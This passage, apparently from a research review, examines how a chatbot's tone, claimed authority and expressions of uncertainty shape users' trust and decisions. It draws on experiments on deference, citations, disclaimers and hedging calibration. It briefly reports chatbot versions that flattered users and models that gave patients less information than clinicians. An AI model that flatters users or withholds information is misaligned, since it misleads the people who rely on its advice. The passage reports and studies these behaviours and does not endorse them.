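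None of these studies tested whether a warm tone comforts someone in distress or helps them keep going for weeks. Over weeks, warmth is also hard to separate from relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot acts like a close friend.

### Blunt and critical replies

Naveed and Fain also tested their four manners on people. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The most critical version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. Participants nevertheless rated it about 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than the version with no instructions about manner. They were also less satisfied with it and trusted it less. They rated the agreeable versions, which flattered them, no better than the version without such instructions.

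The critical chatbot did not detectably change people's opinions more or less often than the others, or make them end the conversation sooner. But people became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the ordinary chatbot. This could mean that it made some of them think again, or that it undermined people who had good reasons for their view. We can't tell which, because policy questions have no agreed correct answers to check people's opinions against.

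In the second study, 198 people drafted two complaint emails and revised them after getting feedback. Those who used the critical chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those who used the ordinary one. A model judge found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails, and the confidence interval excludes an advantage of more than about 0.2 points out of 5. Criticism may help more on a harder task, such as revising a flawed business plan.

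These studies can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it, because the instructions changed both. Separating them would take four versions of the chatbot: one that agrees warmly, one that agrees bluntly, one that disagrees warmly and one that disagrees bluntly.

A rude chatbot can distract people from its message. Participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, called a challenging chatbot "snarky", "crass" and "rude". One found it strange that the chatbot questioned their decision not to vote, and another compared it to "a comedic routine". Some felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable without making them reflect.

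Users may find criticism more helpful when it comes with encouragement. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers that gave feedback after each answer, participants rated criticism combined with encouragement highest for usefulness and for acknowledging what they had said, and criticism alone lowest on both. One participant said the combination gave "direction without feeling harsh", though another thought it still pointed out too many things.

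## Perceived authority: why users defer to a chatbot

A user can dislike a chatbot's tone and still assume that it knows best. The assumption may rest on good evidence, such as a record of right answers, or on something as flimsy as a job title that a developer invented. Testers can vary these sources of authority one at a time while the recommendation stays the same:

| Source of authority | Versions to compare | What else may change |
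|---|---|---|
| Record | An adviser who was right on earlier questions, or wrong | People learn about the subject as well as the adviser |
| Explanation | A recommendation with reasons, or without | Reasons give users something to check |
| Title or persona | "I'm a careers psychologist", or no introduction | Users may ask different questions |
| "AI" or "human" label | The same text under either label | Some users won't believe the label |
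| Citations | The same answer with links, or without | Links can expose a wrong answer |
| Agreement among chatbots | Three that agree, or two and a dissenter | Chatbots agree more often on easy questions |

### A record of right and wrong answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people. The first four conversations in each session established the record: the adviser argued for the right answer in all of them, in half or in none. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer. This is how often people then adopted the adviser's answer:

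| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot conversations (106 people) | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
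| 3, chatbot conversations (97 people) | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, chatbot (140 people) | One they were sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 people) | One they were sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong. In the others, it was right for about half of the participants.

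With feedback, people learned which chatbot to trust, but this could backfire. In the third experiment, 67% gave up a correct answer, even though they had been 95% sure of it on average. The chatbot's good record made them easier to mislead the one time it was wrong.

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong chatbot did slightly better than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but with fewer than 100 people in the two groups, chance could easily explain the gap. People did resist some of the errors. On the first four questions, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched to 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet those who had seen only wrong answers were no warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.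 Someone who asks about opening a bike shop also gets no immediate feedback, since months will pass before they learn whether the advice was good.

Part of the chatbot's influence came from its explanations. In the third experiment, participants who received only a one-line hint naming an answer adopted the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. With feedback, a good record also made hints more persuasive (25% against 6%), so people may have learned how reliable the advice was without forming any bond with the chatbot.

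In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants rather than chatbots. Over all five questions, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% for the chatbot and 50% for the human adviser.

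The human advisers were strangers defending answers the researchers had assigned them, and they often knew no more than the person they were advising. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. The result therefore does not show that people would prefer a chatbot to an accountant or a doctor.

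The first three experiments used students at one US university, and the fourth used US adults recruited online. All five conversations took place in one session, nobody earned money for right answers, and the questions were mostly about physics, probability and logic. The chatbots were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which could have answered correctly had the researchers not assigned their answers. Outside the laboratory, trusting a good chatbot on a physics puzzle is probably sensible, but it is worrying that participants kept trusting a chatbot that gave wrong answers.

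### Aversion to algorithms and deference to them

Older research found that people sometimes rely on a computer's advice less than its accuracy warrants. Jones and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on this tendency, called *algorithm aversion*, and Logg and colleagues (2019) on the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*. Several differences between studies help explain how both can occur.

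One factor is whether people have seen the system fail. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, trust started high and fell as participants learned of the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot was right half the time, its success rate in changing people's minds fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth. An experiment whose participants have already seen the chatbot make mistakes is therefore more likely to find aversion than one that starts with an unfamiliar chatbot.

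Whether users defer also depends on the subject. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) note in *More Isn't Always Better* that people tend to discount algorithms' advice on matters of subjective judgement, such as dating. A user starting a business might accept what a chatbot says about tax but ignore its view of how their partner will cope.

Studies also differ in whether they measure what people think of advice or whether they follow it. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged identical medical advice more harshly when it carried an AI label. But people can criticise advice and still follow it, as the radiologists described earlier did.

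### Titles, personas and labels

Some chatbots present themselves as professionals. In CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026), Ana Ibarra describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious messages with reassurance. Comparing this character with a plain chatbot would be a poor test of how the title "Psychologist" affects users, because the character is also warmer and may seem more responsive.

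Few experiments seem to have given an otherwise identical chatbot a doctor's or therapist's title and measured the effect on users' decisions. Older research on persuasion between people suggests that a title would make users defer more. It is unclear how much more, because many people already defer to a chatbot that has no credentials.

Appealing to authority may also affect users differently from appearing to have it. The chatbots in Jones and colleagues' experiments appealed to authority in only a small share of conversations, and these appeals were associated with less persuasion. This doesn't show that the appeals put people off, because the chatbots used them more when participants disagreed and may have been responding to that resistance. The link was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other tactics.

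The effect of labelling a text "AI" or "human" is easier to test. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave 30 students short texts on eight topics, such as banning TikTok and chemical pollution. They swapped the labels for half of the topics, so that AI-written texts appeared to come from human sources and vice versa. Participants found information with either label about equally helpful. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The students also saw the labels only after they had read the texts and reconsidered their opinions, which may have been too late for the labels to have much influence.

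Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether their adviser was human. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 94% guessed correctly, while those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance. Among those with a human adviser, people who thought they had talked to an AI were about as likely to be persuaded as those who thought they had talked to a person (51% against 47%). The chatbot's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from a belief that AI gives better advice. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random.

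### Citations that few people check

Links can make an answer seem well founded even if nobody opens them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how far they trusted each answer. Each group saw answers with no links, one link or five. The researchers added the links after the chatbot had answered, so they could not affect the wording. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

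People trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), and 42% of participants checked at least once. Some of these checks may have been superficial, because moving the mouse over a link was enough to reveal its web address.

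People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. They may have found an irrelevant source, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The study measured only trust, so it doesn't show whether links made anyone act on bad advice.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, did record whether people accepted a chatbot's answers. Six people were given quiz questions, and they opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. Those who looked accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of answers with an unrelated one. But the published figures also imply that people who never looked accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources and only about 62% of those with matching ones. Without looking, they could not tell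 which sources matched, so the results need replicating with many more people.

A better trial would show users the same answers with links that support the answer, contradict it or are irrelevant to it. If users accept the answers equally often in all three cases, the links are giving the chatbot authority without helping users detect errors.

### Agreement among several chatbots

People who doubt one chatbot can ask another, and agreement between them can be persuasive. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. The study used the usual judge-and-adviser design, with one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple prediction programs with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into words.

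Three advisers made people more accurate than one did, but five did not improve accuracy further. People over-relied on the advice when the advisers largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Making the advisers seem more human did not, on average, increase conformity.

Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of advisers but not how far they agreed. Agreement depended on the case, and cases where all the advisers agreed may have been easier or harder than the others. To isolate the effect of agreement, a tester could show everyone the same case and script the advisers' verdicts, so that some people see a 3–0 vote for an answer and others see a 2–1 vote.

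Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. A unanimous verdict is then right 34.3 ÷ (34.3 + 2.7) = 93% of the time. If the three are copies of one program, they always agree, and their verdict is right only 70% of the time. Chatbots from different companies probably fall between these two cases, because they learn from much of the same text. A user who sees three of them agree that the bike shop is a good idea therefore has weaker evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

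### Disclaimers and referrals

A chatbot can also play down its authority by stating that it is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

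The starting figure is uncertain because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The reported fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images also does not fit the paper's own results for individual models. The four models from 2025 average about 10%, almost entirely because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often included disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Newer studies show that such referrals are still common:

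| Study | Replies | Says it is not a doctor, or similar | Advises seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models from 2025 | Answers to 500 medical questions | 0.97% | not counted |
| Reis and colleagues, 4 models | 908 replies to patients' questions | not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, 41 models | 35,055 replies about mental health | 11% | 85% |

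In *Curbside Chatbots*, the newest count of chatbot disclaimers, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described 19 cases to each model as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking. When the patient was asking, Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models included a disclaimer in at most 2% of replies, compared with 40% for Grok 4.6 and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have become more common since 2025, because the studies used different questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which appears in both, gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions but in only 12% of its replies to Flathers and colleagues' patients. Tracking disclaimers over time requires using the same questions each time.

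The asker's apparent role also affects the answer. Models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. They also gave patients less information. When asked what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the US, in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. Models may therefore be referring patients to a doctor instead of telling them what to ask the doctor about.

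High averages can also hide serious omissions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real health conversations from four countries and rated 128 of them high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was.

None of these studies tested whether disclaimers change what users do. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and many still followed wrong advice. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning's effect is unknown. Reis and colleagues suggest that a clear statement of limits and a referral could build trust. If so, a disclaimer might make some users more willing to follow the rest of the reply.

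### Rules against implying a licence

California restricts the credentials a chatbot may claim. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, extends existing bans on falsely implying a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, explains that the ban covers terms, letters and phrases in a system's functionality and its advertising. A company could therefore break the law if its chatbot called itself a psychologist in conversation. According to the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the law lets state health profession boards act against such claims.

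The law mainly covers claimed credentials. It does not appear to stop a chatbot from giving health advice in a fluent, clinical style, which may persuade people even if the chatbot claims no credentials.

Other states go further. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In August 2026, California's legislators were considering another bill, SB 903. Ibarra reported that it would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy.

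Courts may also have to decide where general advice ends and unlicensed practice begins. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) discusses Pennsylvania's case over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, a platform for companion chatbots.

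### Measuring authority

To measure perceived authority, researchers can ask users how expert and honest the chatbot seemed, how often it was wrong, and whether they would follow its advice in real life. It is better to ask about expertise and honesty separately, because participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment could tell that the always-wrong chatbot was often wrong but were unsure whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

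Ratings are not enough, though. Those participants rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong chatbot's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them had just followed it on the last question. A tester should also measure how often users give up a correct answer because the chatbot contradicts it. This is over-reliance counted only on questions that users first got right.

Some people would change their answer without any advice, especially if they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated how many from people's confidence. They assumed that a person with confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance (1 − c) ÷ 2 of the time. That gives about 40% for the unsure participants in the first experiment and 3% for the very confident ones in the third. With feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 61% of the first group and 21% of the second. The first rate is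 almost three times the second, but they exceed chance by similar amounts, 21 and 18 points, although the second excess was not statistically significant. Because the formula for chance is an assumption, it would be safer to compare these rates with those of a group that answers twice without advice.

For questions that users can't answer alone, the tester can have the chatbot contradict an expert. For example, every participant could first read an accountant's estimate that a bike shop will take 14 months to break even. The chatbot then argues that it will take six, and introduces itself to a random half of participants as a small-business specialist. If more people in that half adopt the chatbot's figure, the title has increased the chatbot's authority. The chatbot should be right in some cases and the accountant in others, because users who always side with the accountant are also deferring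 to a title.

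## Uncertainty: what the chatbot admits it does not know

A chatbot's "probably" helps only if the chatbot uses the word for answers that are less reliable, the user understands it roughly as meant, and the user makes a better decision because of it. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. The chatbot might be just as accurate when it says "probably" as when it says "certainly". A user might take "probably" for politeness. A user who understands that the chatbot is unsure might still follow its answer because they have nothing better to go on. A tester who measures only final decisions won't know which condition failed.

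### Whether the words match the accuracy

To compare hedges with accuracy, a tester has to turn words into numbers, usually by asking people what chance of being right a phrase suggests to them. *Calibration error* is the average gap between that number and the share of answers that were right, weighted by how many answers use each phrase. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Wording | Answers | Readers take it to mean | Share that were right | Gap |
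|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 40 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| "Certainly" | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

calibration error = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13 points

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so that overconfidence in one place can't cancel underconfidence in another. The direction is worth reporting separately, because overconfident wording encourages users to rely on the chatbot too much and underconfident wording encourages them to rely on it too little.

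A chatbot can have no calibration error and still be unhelpful. The one in the example is right 72% of the time. If it attached "I'm 72% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, 48 of the 72 right answers contained "certainly", and 16 of the 28 wrong ones contained "probably". The right answer sounds surer in 48 × 16 = 768 of the 2,016 possible pairs, and 960 pairs are ties, so the score is (768 + 480) ÷ 2,016 = 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

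Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured both on models of that year. They had crowdworkers rate 10,000 hedged answers from 0 to 100 for confidence, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure:

| Set of questions | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | Discrimination, no instruction | Discrimination, told to hedge |
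|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 48.4 points | 34.2 points | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| NQ-Open | 25.4 points | 21.1 points | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| PopQA | 29.2 points | 23.1 points | 56.7% | 66.5% |

The model answered about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and nearly 60% of those in NQ-Open. This gap probably explains much of the difference in calibration error, because a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything will look worst calibrated on the hardest questions. One line in the prompt helped on all three sets, so two products built on the same model could differ considerably in how well their hedges work.

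Tao and colleagues also asked the model for a percentage instead of words. On the two easier sets, the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better than hedges did, but they were further from the true rates.

Two tests from 2026 help explain why hedges track accuracy poorly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models at least use each hedge consistently. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions. Whenever a model wrote a phrase such as "I think", they had it answer the same question several more times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the original sentence. They averaged this share across all the sentences in which the model used the phrase, and took the result as the confidence the phrase stands for in that model.

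These averages held up fairly well on new questions from the same set, but less well on other sets. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 11 points to 26, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 8 to 12. So a model's "probably" may express a different level of confidence about medicine than about films. Most models ranked the phrases similarly across sets, largely because sentences with no hedge ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be more informative than which hedge it picks.

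A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Liu and Cohan compared consistency with accuracy across sets of questions. The correlation between a phrase's confidence and the model's accuracy averaged 0.63 for GPT-5 but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a high correlation shows only that a phrase stands for more confidence on easier sets, not whether a particular answer is more likely to be wrong when the model hedges. To find that out, a tester has to sort the answers by phrase and mark each one right or wrong.

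Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can put a probability into words when they don't have to judge their own knowledge. They gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and drug reactions, and asked them to choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again. But they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one, and still sometimes did so when given the key figures ready-made. Seven of the nine were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the averages are weak evidence about the largest chatbots. The score also penalised models for leaving some of the phrases unused.

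### Guessing instead of abstaining

A chatbot can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, covers factual questions on subjects including health, law, business and software. One of its results is a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted to not knowing:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

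In autumn 2026, this rate ran from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model described in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The 59% does not mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right. Two invented chatbots, each given 100 questions, show how much this matters:

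| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 12 ÷ 92 = 13% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% | 6 ÷ 46 = 13% |

A reader is equally likely to be misled by an answer from either chatbot, but A gets far more questions right and B abstains far more often when it doesn't have the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles A, as only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had the best net score, 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, it got about 12% wrong and its guessing rate was about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%.

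Hallucination rates from different sources are hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a rate of 4.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found 51% for the same model at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies almost certainly measured different things. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so its higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, 59%, is not evidence that the newer model guesses more.

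The rate also does not measure hedging. "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" presumably counts as an attempt, just as "1987" does, although the hedged reply gives the user a reason to check.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users never see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study had 301 participants and tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

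When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. The overestimate may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted the models' confidence to range from very low to very high, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and participants used to better answers had no way of knowing this. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

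In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The three opening phrases were "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers' confidence rose with each step. Among replies whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So people can use informative hedges, at least on quiz questions where the reply opens with one plain phrase.

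Longer explanations also made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Perhaps a long explanation seems to have taken more work, or contains more true statements, which make the doubtful one more believable. A chatbot that explains its doubts writes a longer reply, so length can mask the effect of a hedge. A tester can separate the two effects by writing short and long versions of both the sure and the unsure answer.

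Some readers do treat detail as a warning sign. In interviews for *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people marked passages they doubted in long AI-written texts, and very specific details often made them suspicious. But the researchers had asked them to look for problems, which people reading for advice may not do.

Averages also hide how much readers disagree about a phrase. In the invented example, readers took "probably" to mean 70%. If half of them took it to mean 50% and the other half 90%, the average would still be 70%, but readers would be 20 points away from the true 60% on average, and the calibration error would be 17 points instead of 13. Tao and colleagues' data suggest that such disagreement is common. They kept only the ratings close to the average for each level of confidence, about 12,800 of 50,000. Careless workers may have given many of the rest, but probably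 not all.

People also differ over why a chatbot hedges. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) asked 186 people who had seen an AI system express uncertainty why they thought it had done so. Just over half thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it hedged to seem more human, to avoid liability or to follow a rule about medical advice. Users who think a hedge is just a legal formality have little reason to check the answer.

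### Whether people decide better

The same study is the best-known experiment on hedging and decisions. In 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions, and everyone could search the web. One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). These are the estimated averages:

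| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "it's unclear" had weaker effects that were not significant. The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other on either outcome, so the study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, and one participant found it "very non-committal".

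When the AI was wrong, seeing its answers made people less accurate, and first-person hedges recovered a little under half of that loss. People who saw no AI answers still did best on those questions. They also did at least as well as the other groups overall, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The gain in accuracy therefore can't have come from people learning which answers to doubt. They became warier in general, which made them more accurate with this AI. To find out whether *informative* hedges help, a tester needs one group that sees hedges mostly on wrong answers and another that sees the same number placed at random. If both groups improve equally, the information in the hedges made no difference.

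### Marking single words and steps

A long reply can be right on some points and wrong on others, and a single hedge at the top won't show which. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely helps. They gave 192 people medical questions similar to those in the earlier study, with fixed answers written by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty markings. Another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted in red.

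| What the marks covered | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, not less. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the marks did not help people spot its errors. One possible reason is that marking a few words in red makes the rest look verified. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true, since a model may split probability between "begin" and "start" but give a false date a high probability.

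The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The paper's figures for these rates vary between analyses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. It did not make them more accurate, and they felt less sure of their own answers.

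None of the formats detectably changed accuracy. The bar, the diagram and the red shading differed in how precisely they marked the uncertainty, how they looked and how the researchers calculated it, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. Villavicencio and colleagues defend varying all three together as realistic. To find out whether precision itself matters, a tester could write the hedges in plain words and change only what they refer to, so that one group reads "I'm not sure about any of this" and another reads "I'm not sure about the tax".

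People may also notice a doubtful passage and not know what to do about it. Mei and colleagues built a tool that explains why each passage is doubtful and offers possible next steps. In a trial with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient than confidence marks alone. A chatbot could do something similar in a sentence: "I'm not sure this grant is still open, so look at the council's website before you count on it."

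### What hedging costs

The most obvious drawback of hedging is that people reject good advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge on a wrong answer raised users' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but on a right answer it lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. First-person hedges had smaller effects in the same directions. These comparisons were exploratory, and the estimates are rough.

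With a more reliable chatbot, hedging can do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and people react to impersonal hedges as they did in the experiment. If the chatbot hedges every answer, users lose about 105 correct answers (900 × 11.7%) and gain about 15 (100 × 15.2%). If it hedges 60 of the wrong answers and only 45 of the right ones, they lose about 5 and gain about 9. Hedging helps in the second case only because most of the hedged answers are wrong. People might react differently to a chatbot they know to be reliable, but adding "I'm not sure" to every answer probably makes users' decisions worse.

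Hedges can also lose their effect when users see them too often. When the chatbot hedges 60 wrong answers and 45 right ones, a user who checks every hedged answer finds a mistake 57% of the time. A more cautious chatbot might hedge 90 of the wrong answers and 450 of the right ones. It flags more errors, but the user finds nothing wrong in five out of six checks and may well stop checking. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major platforms all warn users about mistakes, and that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

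That doesn't prove that repetition is the cause, because people may have ignored the warnings from the start. Both medical experiments asked only eight questions in one session, which is too few to tell. A trial could give people 50 answers over a week, keep constant the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and compare how often people check the first ten hedged answers and the last ten.

Hedging can distress people who use a chatbot for company. Suppose someone whose husband died in the spring asks whether they will ever feel normal again. "Outcomes vary, and some people do not recover" is accurate but could be frightening. "You will, I promise" is kind, but the chatbot can't know that. It could admit the uncertainty once and then ask about the person's experience: "I can't tell you when it will ease. Is it worse at night?" A tester would have to measure distress as well as understanding,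 since a reply could improve one and worsen the other.

Chatbots may already give less information to users in distress. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Some anxious people would prefer not to hear the number, but others are anxious because nobody will tell them. A chatbot can ask which is true of the user, or offer the figure and let them decide.

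### Facts, evidence and values

A chatbot that says "I'd put the chance that this is the better choice at 65%" combines several kinds of uncertainty in one precise-sounding number. If a user is deciding whether to leave a salaried job to open a bike shop, one uncertainty is whether the shop will cover the mortgage within a year, which is a matter of fact. Another is how much boredom the user will put up with for a safe salary. That depends on what the user values, so more evidence about bike shops would not settle it.

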